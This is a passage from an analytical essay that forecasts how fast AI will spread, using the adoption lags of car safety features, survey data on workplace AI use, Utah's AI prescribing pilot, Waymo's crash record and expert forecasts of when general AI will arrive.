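The critics are right that the headline comparison can't settle the matter. But low cost is also a reason to expect a technology to spread quickly, so a forecaster shouldn't remove its effect from the comparison. The objection about hours is stronger, and answering it would require an estimate of hours of PC use in the mid-1980s made the same way as the estimate for AI.

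Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with a wider set of household technologies, such as the telephone and the microwave oven. Newer technologies have generally spread faster, and extending that trend to 2022 predicts that a new one would take about eight years to reach 10% of households and about 12 to reach 50%. ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans as weekly users in just under two years, and 30% about six months later. The fit includes only technologies that eventually reached 70% of households, so it has the same survivorship bias as a list of successful car features. This should make the historical lags look shorter, which if anything strengthens Epoch's conclusion that ChatGPT's early adoption was unusually fast.

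### Later waves, and a revised starting point

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that 54.6% of working-age adults used generative AI, up 10 points in a year. That increase is measured from a revised figure for the first wave, in the third quarter of 2024, which was originally published as 39.4% and is now 44.6% in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The share using it at work in the past week was also revised, from 24.1% to 28.2%. The economists may now weight or clean the responses differently.

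This matters most for work hours, the measure that sceptics quote. The current series starts at 4.1% in late 2024, above the 0.5% to 3.5% range first published for that August. Even allowing for a few months' growth, much of the difference must come from the method. The earlier estimate is now out of date, and it was probably too low even for August 2024.

| Measure, among employed adults | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
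|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Respondents report their own AI use by choosing from ranges, such as how long they used it on a typical day. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours* that these answers, combined with hours and days worked, give a lower and an upper bound, and the series reports the midpoint. Non-users count as zero. If users work average hours, 6.3% of all work hours means that weekly users use AI for about 16% of their work hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

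The Census survey of workers offers a rough check on the time saved. Of those who had used AI in the past week, 31% said it saved one or two hours, 15% said three or four, and 15% said more than four. Another 10% said it saved nothing, and 3% said it took them more time. If the remaining quarter saved half an hour each, and "more than four" means five, the average user saved just under two hours. Averaged across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, that is about 1.9% of a 38-hour week, close to the 2.2% in the table. Both figures rely on workers' own estimates, so the match shows that their answers are consistent, but they could all be overestimating.

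### Who uses it first

Job type explains more of AI's early spread than any equivalent of a car's luxury trim level does. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries Gallup tracks, the share ranged from 8% to 17%.

Willison averaged Census figures from six surveys up to October 2026 and found that 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI. The share fell to 21.1% among businesses with five to nine employees. It was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among those with one to four, perhaps because an owner who does all the paperwork has a lot to gain from a chatbot.

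In the first wave of their survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that workers with a bachelor's degree were about twice as likely as those without one to use generative AI at work, and that use was generally more common among higher earners. They found similar patterns by education and occupation in the early spread of the PC.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured AI use task by task. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they used AI for. They describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six and for no task, so people doing nearly the same work differ in whether they use it.

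The standard "exposure scores", which predict which jobs AI could affect, explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, possibly because of privacy rules or weaker technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more. Bick and colleagues also found that workers who use AI for one task are more likely to take it up for others, which is consistent with the main barrier being learning how to use it. If so, use within each job should deepen as people gain experience. Learning can't be the whole explanation for patchy use of new technology, though, because seat belts required none and most people still didn't wear them.

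Differences between countries are larger. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated from the company's product data that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones. It put the United Arab Emirates at 64% and the United States at 28.3%. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in September 2025 that countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person.

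These companies see actual use, which surveys can't, but they see mainly their own customers, choose what to publish, and sell the product whose adoption they report. Microsoft's American figure is about half of the 54.6% that Bick, Blandin and Deming found in the same year. Usage records can miss people who use several devices or use AI inside other software, while survey respondents may count having tried AI once. Still, the survey does not look obviously inflated, because its estimate of ChatGPT use is close to that of a survey that sampled addresses at random.

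Chat records are even weaker evidence about jobs. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft on which tasks people use AI for, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was at most 0.4. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Software that classifies chats without users' job titles can count a lawyer polishing a contract and a nurse tidying a report as editors.

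### The price of a fixed level of ability

AI's price has fallen far faster than the cost of a driver airbag, which dropped by 63% in two decades. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (chunks of text, each a little shorter than a word) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. This is a 280-fold fall, or roughly 19-fold a year.

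Two cautions apply to the 280-fold figure. A small model can match a larger one on a well-known test without matching it on other work, partly because test questions leak into training data. A company's bill can also rise while token prices fall sharply, because a system that works through a task on its own can use thousands of times more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

About 20% of respondents to McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, said that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

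Price explains little about the spread of chatbots among individuals, because most users have never paid anything. According to figures Epoch AI collected from press reports, ChatGPT grew from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025, while its paying users grew from 6 million to 20 million, so the paying share fell from about 5.5% to 4%. Free users generally got weaker models or tight limits on the best ones. Their access to AI was roughly like a base-trim buyer's access to driver assistance in 2016, except that they could upgrade without buying another car.

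### Use has outrun profit

Most companies that use AI don't yet report higher profits from it. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their company's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that were rolling it out at scale rose from 38% to 44%. Among respondents who used AI, 80% said it had made them personally more productive.

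McKinsey sells advice on how to close that gap, so it has an incentive to report one. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the economists' survey in the table above, found much the same. Of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had changed their total employment in the past six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

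The simplest explanation for the missing profit is dilution. If AI saves 2.2% of working hours and workers spend some of the saved time on other things, an executive would find it hard to notice the effect on one company's profit, though the effect on a whole economy would still be large. Low use therefore accounts for much of the missing profit without assuming that the technology works badly. Antilock brakes were the opposite case, since nearly everyone who had them used them and the expected benefit still didn't arrive.

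### Prescriptions in Utah

Car regulators usually speed up a feature's adoption by requiring it. In medicine and driving, the law instead restricts AI at first, reserving the work for a licensed person until someone grants an exception.

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then check decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and after that they review only a weekly sample. The system can choose from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Utah had already allowed a different company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for people with chronic conditions.

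The stages depend on the number of patients rather than years, so a popular service could pass through them in weeks. If none of 500 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm would probably be below 0.6%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of patients. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have only about a 40% chance of appearing among them. That seems tolerable for acne creams, but much less so for drugs that can kill. A forecaster could reasonably expect low-risk medicine to open up first, with each new class of drugs needing a larger trial.

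The pilot represents the lowest level of spread, since it offers access to an AI prescriber for only one condition in one state. It doesn't measure how many patients would choose one.

### Driverless taxis

Robotaxis are the AI product most like a car safety feature, because a company has to build physical vehicles and there is a record of their miles and crashes. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and limited service in Austin in 2024. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and the number has probably grown since.

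Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the IIHS, give Waymo's miles without a human driver:

| City | First full or partial year | Miles that year | Miles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.0 million |

Waymo's driverless miles in San Francisco rose from 70,000 to 13.5 million in two years, while Phoenix took four years to reach 20.9 million. Later cities seem to start faster, as one would expect if much of the early work was developing the driving system. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in its four cities, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same places, or about 4,400 for each Waymo mile. By comparison, airbags were on 2% of American cars six years after they returned to the market.

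IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Overall, injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

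Crash reports for automated cars and human drivers are not directly comparable, because until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. To adjust for this, the researchers narrowed 1,692 company reports to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged from each account whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They concluded that only 22% would have been reported, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars without a driver.

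With 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 60% to 75%. The researchers' judgement calls are a bigger source of doubt. Even if they were too lenient and the correct count was double, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower overall, though in San Francisco it would be higher than human drivers'.

No one died in the driverless crashes in the study, but the data can't yet show whether robotaxis prevent deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one would be expected in 50 million miles. Waymo's cars also stayed off freeways in those years, and the comparison covers only the parts of the cities and the conditions in which the company chose to operate.

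Waymo also outlasted two rivals. Uber ended its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors' Cruise did the same after a car dragged a pedestrian who had been knocked into its path. Of the 159 crashes the researchers thought people would have reported, 50 involved Cruise vehicles. Nobody can calculate Cruise's crash rate because, unlike Waymo, it did not publish its miles in enough detail, and no national rule requires companies to. The one driverless service with a good published safety record is therefore also the one that chose to release its data, and a forecaster should not assume that the next company's cars will do as well.

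## Forecasts of AI adoption built on past diffusion

For more than a decade, forecasters have used older technologies to predict when driverless cars would arrive, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Forecasts based on earlier car technologies have been more accurate so far than those based on smartphones. But the largest errors were about when a working product would go on sale, which diffusion lags can't predict because they are measured from first sale.

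### What forecasters compared driverless cars with

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research group, has been revising the same report since 2013. Litman (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, draws on six earlier technologies. One is the electric car, which has been on and off the market for over a century. The other five are these:

| Technology | Time Litman counts | Level reached |
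|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmissions | 50 years (1940s to 1990s) | 90% of new vehicles in North America |
| Airbags | 25 years (1973 to 1998) | All new vehicles, by mandate |
| Navigation systems | Over 30 years | Probably over 80% |
| Hybrid engines | Over 25 years | About 4% |
| Subscription services such as OnStar | 15 years | 5–10% |

The list has one advantage over HLDI's in that it includes technologies that stayed small, but its measure is less carefully defined. Its 25 years for airbags end when the law required them in new vehicles, and by Kahane's figures airbags did not reach 95% of cars on the road until 2012.

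Litman concludes that new vehicle technologies normally need three to five decades to reach 90% of the fleet, and applies this to self-driving cars. He expects the first Level 5 cars, which need no driver in any normal conditions, in the late 2020s. Level 4 cars, such as robotaxis, can drive themselves only within set limits. He estimates that autonomous models won't make up half of new sales until 2045 at the earliest, or half of the fleet until about 2060.

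Lavasani, Jin and Du (2016), in *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, chose a different reference class. Lavasani's doctoral dissertation, *Potential Implication of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Travel Behavior and System Modeling* (Sadat Lavasani Bozorg, 2016), gives the method in detail. Lavasani rejected automatic transmissions and rear cameras because they changed only part of the driving task and met little resistance. He instead used American sales of the Toyota Prius from 2001 to 2014, and added data on internet and mobile phone subscriptions to account for how readily Americans take up new technology.

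He fitted a Bass model, a standard marketing tool. If *F* is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, the chance that a remaining one buys this year is *p* + *qF*. Here *p* covers people who buy on their own initiative, and *q* covers people who copy others. The generalised version multiplies that chance by a factor that rises when the product gets cheaper. The Prius cost 56% more than a Toyota Corolla in 2001 and 34% more in 2014.

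Prius sales are an odd basis for forecasting a technology that might replace driving. They peaked at about 181,000 a year in 2007 and fell to 99,000 by 2014, and hybrids made up only 2% to 3% of American sales in the 2010s, by Litman's figures. Such data can help estimate how quickly a niche market fills, but not how big the market for driverless cars will be. Lavasani and colleagues therefore had to assume a market size, which they set at 75%. With sales starting in 2025, they estimated about 8 million vehicles after ten years and saturation after 35, a lag similar to those HLDI projects for car safety features.

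Talebian and Mishra (2018), in *Predicting the adoption of connected autonomous vehicles*, simulated buyers who put off a radical innovation until their peers reassure them, rather than using a single past technology. According to a summary by the American transport policy group SSTI, *When will everyone have a Connected Autonomous Vehicle?* (2018), the fleet would be almost fully autonomous by 2050 only if prices fell by 15% to 20% every year from 2025. If prices fell by 5% a year, about 15% of the fleet would be autonomous by then.

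The car record is useful for choosing between those scenarios. The cost of a driver airbag fell by 63% in 20 years, or roughly 5% a year. A fall of 15% a year for 25 years would leave the price at under 2% of its starting level. Software prices fall that much, and computer chip prices have done so, but no cost in Simons's teardowns fell nearly as much.

### How the driverless forecasts have done

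| Who and when | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, then head of Google's car project, 2015 | Self-driving so common by 2019 that his son would never need a licence | Wrong |
| Urmson, 2019 | Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of self-driving vehicles on the road within five years | Right |
| Several industry and investor reports, 2016–17 | Most vehicles autonomous by 2030 | Out of reach |
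| Lavasani and colleagues, 2016 | 8 million vehicles ten years after a 2025 launch | Behind, since the launch has slipped |
| Litman, 2026 | About 0% of travel in the 2020s | Right so far, after rounding |

Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024. That takes about 800 cars if each covers 50,000 miles a year, so Urmson's second forecast was good. Litman's figure of zero also holds up, because Waymo drove only about 0.001% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. His label for the decade, "development and testing", fits less well now that Waymo sells hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

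If the 2030 forecasts are about the share of vehicles that drive themselves, fleet turnover alone rules them out. Americans register about 16 million new vehicles a year and have about 292 million on the road. If every vehicle sold from January 2027 drove itself, the share at the end of 2030 would be about 22%. Turnover doesn't rule out a forecast about miles as easily, because those 65 million vehicles could cover nearly all the miles Americans now drive if each drove 50,000 miles a year as a taxi. But nobody can build, license and run that many robotaxis by 2030.

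Litman attributes the optimists' errors to their reference class of digital cameras, smartphones and personal computers. Most of them also had a financial interest in the industry. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain Urmson's first wrong forecast, which was about when the technology would work. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also describes past predictions as overly optimistic. The best early judgement on Litman's list came from Raquel Urtasun, who ran a self-driving laboratory at Uber and said in 2017 that "on a small set of roads, we are fairly close". She added that nobody had a solution that would work everywhere, and both statements are still about right nine years later.

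Autonomous driving has advanced more slowly in private cars than in taxis. Mercedes-Benz was one of the first carmakers to offer a Level 3 system, in 2021, as a subscription on two expensive models, for use in dense motorway traffic in good weather. It dropped the system in its early 2026 model update in favour of an improved Level 2, and BMW reportedly plans to do the same, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles*. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous vehicles timeline and roadmap ahead* predicts that assisted cars will outnumber autonomous ones among new private cars through 2035 and beyond, and that large robotaxi services will be limited to select cities for the next decade.

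Litman's own dates have hardly moved since 2015, when Mobility Lab published *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds*. His forecast has held up better over those 11 years than most in this field, though he may also be slow to update. In his April 2026 edition, he still writes that, optimistically, autonomous vehicles will be safe and reliable by 2025.

### Lags measured across many technologies

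A larger reference class makes a forecaster less dependent on one odd case such as the Prius. The McKinsey Global Institute used one in its 2017 report *A future that works*, which estimated that automation could take over half of today's work activities by about 2055, give or take 20 years. For the adoption stage, it found that past technologies had taken roughly 8 to 28 years to go from commercial availability to 90% adoption. Adoption time alone therefore varies by 20 years, half the width of the whole forecast.

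In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but lags varied widely and were shorter for newer technologies. Their lag runs from invention to a country's first use, so it is quite different from HLDI's and excludes the spread within the country. It suits questions such as when farmers in a poor country will first have a useful AI tool. The 45-year average is probably far too long for chatbots, which reached most countries within months of their launch.

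In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) finds that standard methods of fitting an S-curve to early data tend to underestimate its final level. This bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible, and the estimates vary a lot between data sets. These findings are discouraging for anyone forecasting from four years of data. Wagenvoort corrects for the bias by simulating many curves with the same growth and noise as the real data, measuring how far the fitting method misses their final levels, and adjusting the real estimate accordingly.

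ChatGPT's early history looks like an example. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in September 2025 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in about two months but only 200 million a year later, and inferred that it had run out of curious early users. By Epoch AI's figures, it had 500 million by April 2025. A ceiling fitted to the slowdown would have been much too low.

Wagenvoort also compiled 120 historical growth curves. They were systematically asymmetric, with growth peaking before the halfway mark and then a long tail. A single curve shape explained nearly 95% of the variation across technologies. The asymmetry is good evidence that the symmetrical Fisher-Pry curve doesn't fit the last stage of adoption. In car fleets the long tail comes from old cars, but it evidently appears in other technologies too.

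His ranges are as useful as his curve. When he tested the method on past technologies, outcomes fell inside its ranges about as often as they should. For solar power, the method gives a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90% interval from 13 to 470. The top of that interval is 36 times the bottom, even though solar power has a far longer record than generative AI.

Wagenvoort's 120 curves cover only technologies with a complete S-curve and leave out the data from their decline. That makes sense for studying the curves' shape, but the collection, like HLDI's list, can't be used to estimate how often technologies stall. Fitting the ceiling to early data usually puts it too low. HLDI made the opposite error by fixing it at 100%, and forecast that 95% of vehicles would have curve-adaptive headlights by 2045.

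### Why diffusion might take decades

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly because its mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods are harder to check before release, and their failures can be hard to spot. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

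The need for safety also slows learning. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours, while a self-driving car improves by driving, and its makers can expand each round of testing only as far as the previous round proved safe. Learning to drive therefore took over two decades.

They compare AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised the work. The parallel is good, but it has more to do with turnover than they suggest. Factories, like cars, last a long time, and part of electricity's lag was presumably the time old buildings took to wear out. How far the parallel applies to AI depends on whether firms have to replace anything comparable.

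Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered critics of their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in September 2025, in their newsletter of the same name. Their main reply was that deployment is not the same as diffusion, because people may not use a tool they have been given. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but mostly for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

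The doctors' figure fits the slow climb the essay predicts, although it is now two years old. But use of the thinking models rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so users didn't have to change their habits. Similarly, drivers left lane-departure systems on more often when switching them off meant going through a menu. Low use of a new capability can therefore reflect a poor default and can end suddenly.

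Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they published in November while announcing a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They now put more weight on shortening the delays. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials become the obstacle. Many sceptics end the argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask how to make trials faster. They criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

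### The case for faster diffusion

Critics' most concrete reason to think that old lags will mislead is that software has no old fleet to replace. In the toy model, fleet turnover accounts for more than half of ESC's lag to 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment removes a step, but think it made diffusion only "slightly faster". The car record suggests they underrate this effect, at least for tools that people can use without changing anything else.

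Capability also keeps rising while people adopt. A car sold in 1995 kept its 1995 airbag, whereas someone who signed up for a chatbot in 2023 now has a far better one without having adopted anything again. Each improvement can make the tool worthwhile for people who had tried it and given up. In the blog post *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) reduces the whole dispute to this point. If AI eventually covers everything a person can do, including managing other AIs, then the usual comparisons fail. theahura suggests this might happen as companies pay to record people doing their jobs and train the next model on the recordings. Another blogger, oliviahelens, thinks the "normal technology" essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true (*AI is Not Normal Technology*). That guess about readers may be right, but it doesn't help estimate the speed of diffusion.

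The boldest argument is that AI will help install itself. Much of the delay in adopting software is skilled work, such as connecting it to old systems, rewriting procedures and training staff. In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to do this. Unlike airbags, AI systems may be able to do this work themselves, in which case adoption would speed up as they improve.

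The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is on the fast side of the dispute. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it reports that its timelines have become slightly shorter. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This definition covers use as well as ability, which makes it a better milestone than a test score. But an AI company can adopt AI more easily than almost any other organization, because it has expert staff, no regulator to satisfy and a product it built itself. Quick adoption there is therefore weak evidence of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

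The main reply is that many delays aren't caused by the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment although its drawbacks are well known. A more capable AI can't approve its own use, carry legal liability or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most work, so the steps that are still slow are often held up by rules.

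This reply works well for medicine and driving but much less well for office work, where a manager can simply decide to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test that possibility directly. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The team sees a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

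### What expert panels expect

Panels of forecasters offer a check that doesn't depend on choosing one past technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records).

The question defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

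The experts' even-odds date is later than 2050 because of the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. Interpolating between their dates gives about 2057. The question also asks what a majority of the panel will agree on, so panellists have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, needed a correction after a critic found an error involving that kind of question.

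These are dates for a first sale, so estimating the effects means adding a diffusion lag, though weaker systems would have spread long before. The panel may also underestimate how fast capability is improving. Experts in the same survey expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, which runs the benchmark, measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours. Driverless car forecasters erred in the opposite direction, so neither group's record can simply be used to correct the other's forecasts.

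### From car lags to dates for AI

The toy turnover model can turn the car record into rough dates for AI. Its inputs are *L*, the life of the old equipment, and *r*, the length of the roll-out, or ramp. The feature reaches half the fleet after (*r* + *L*)/2 years and 95% of it after *L* + *r* − √(0.1*rL*) years.

Software updated on a server leaves almost no old equipment to replace, so *L* is near zero. The share of users then follows the ramp and reaches 95% after 0.95*r* years. With ESC's 17-year ramp, that takes about 16 years, compared with 35.5 years when car turnover is included. If firms also had to wait for three-year software contracts to expire, *L* would be 3 and the lag would be a little under 18 years.

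The ramps in the car record vary more than the final lags do:

| Feature | What pushed it | Ramp *r* | 95% if *L* is 0 | 95% if *L* is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags (cars) | Rule with a cheaper alternative | 11 years | 10 years | 31 years |
| Rear camera | Mandate | 16 years | 15 years | 35 years |
| ESC | Mandate | 17 years | 16 years | 35.5 years |
| AEB | Ratings and a pledge | 17 years | 16 years | 35.5 years |
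| ABS | Mostly the market | 25 years | 24 years | 42 years |

These ramps have two weaknesses as a basis for forecasting AI adoption. They describe carmakers' decisions to fit a feature, and a carmaker takes about five years to work through its vehicle range. Software makers have no such cycle, and the slow part for them is getting people to use the product. The ramps also aren't linear. AEB was on 4% of new vehicles nine years after launch and 94% eight years after that.

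**A chat assistant at work.** Adoption here means the share of American employees who use AI at least a few times a week. Time is counted from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and *L* is zero. By August 2026, ESC's ramp would have put 22% of employees at that level, and the airbag's ramp 34%. Gallup found 32%, so the airbag's ramp is the better predictor here.

The share of employees using AI weekly rose by nine percentage points in the last year. If that pace continues, the share reaches half in 2028 and 95% in 2033. If the pace drops by half, the dates become 2030 and 2040. Both forecasts assume every job has a use for AI, which is doubtful for jobs such as roofing. If the share can't exceed 70%, it gets within a few points of that limit by about 2030 at the current pace.

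Forecasts based on work hours span a much wider range. AI assisted 4.1% of work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in spring 2026. If that growth continued in a straight line, AI would assist half of all hours in about 2056. On a Fisher-Pry curve, where the ratio of assisted to unassisted hours keeps growing at the same rate, it would reach half in 2035. With so little data, the choice of curve affects the forecast more than anything in the car record.

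The assistant is like an optional car feature that the driver also has to switch on, so the closest comparison is seat belts before the belt laws. It becomes more like standard equipment when a software company builds it into a word processor, and an employer's requirement to use it works like a belt law. New York's law raised belt use by 41 percentage points within months, so if many employers required the assistant at around the same time, adoption could be faster than in both cases above.

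**AI prescribing.** The measure is the share of American clinics and pharmacies offering AI prescriptions for routine conditions, with time counted from Utah's acne pilot in October 2026. The car record is a particularly poor source for *r* because car rules require a feature, while medical rules forbid one until it is approved. The spread of laws from state to state is a better guide. New York passed the first adult seat belt law in 1984, and 47 states had one ten years later.

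The same formula works if *r* is the time it takes for all states to permit AI prescribing and *L* is the time providers in a state take to offer it once they may. In a fast case, *r* is ten years, as with belt laws, and *L* is five years, as with a carmaker extending a technology across its range. The lag to 95% is then about 13 years, which gives 2039. In a slow case, *r* is 20 years and *L* is 17 years, so the lag is 31 years, which gives 2058.

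The fast case is optimistic because AI doctors have no federal push comparable to the one behind belt laws. The 1984 airbag rule gave states a reason to pass those laws quickly, since it would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had done so. Riskier drugs will also probably need their own trials. Of the car cases, AI doctors most resemble a rated feature, because a published safety record could persuade regulators and insurers much as IIHS grades persuaded buyers. But a bad early case could do as much damage as Cruise's accident did.

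**Driving systems built into private cars.** *L* keeps its full value because the cameras, sensors and backup brakes come with the car. Adoption is measured as the share of vehicles that let the driver look away from the road. Mercedes-Benz's withdrawn system looks like a false start, as General Motors' 1974 airbags were, so the time has to be counted from a lasting launch, which hasn't happened yet.

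In the fast case, which assumes a 2028 launch, the airbag's 11-year ramp and a 25-year car life, half the fleet has the system by 2046 and 95% by about 2059. In the slow case, which assumes a 2032 launch, a 35-year ramp and a 26-year car life, the fleet reaches those shares by 2062 and 2083.

The 35-year ramp comes from Litman. With a launch in 2028 and a 25-year car life, the technology reaches half of new sales in about 2045 and half the fleet in 2058, almost exactly his headline dates. His forecast is therefore equivalent to the toy model with a ramp twice as long as ESC's. Whether that is too slow depends on the price, which could keep a system this complicated on luxury models for a long time.

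The fast case could be shorter if carmakers fit the hardware for other reasons and add the driving ability later by software update, because fleet turnover would then start years before the system goes on sale. Tesla already sells its supervised system this way.

So far these systems are optional extras, and the one from Mercedes-Benz has followed the same path as curve-adaptive headlights. Automakers seem unlikely to make a pledge like the one for AEB until there is evidence that a private car prevents crashes while its driver looks away. A mandate is even further off. In Litman's planning timeline, the question of requiring autonomous cars doesn't come up until the 2060s.

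| AI use | Closest car case | 50% reached | 95% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly use of an assistant at work | Optional, with use as a separate step | 2028–2030 | 2033–2040, or never |
| AI prescribing for routine conditions | Rated, once the law permits it | 2034–2045 | 2039–2058 |
| Eyes-off driving in private cars | Optional, with one false start | 2046–2062 | 2059–2083 |
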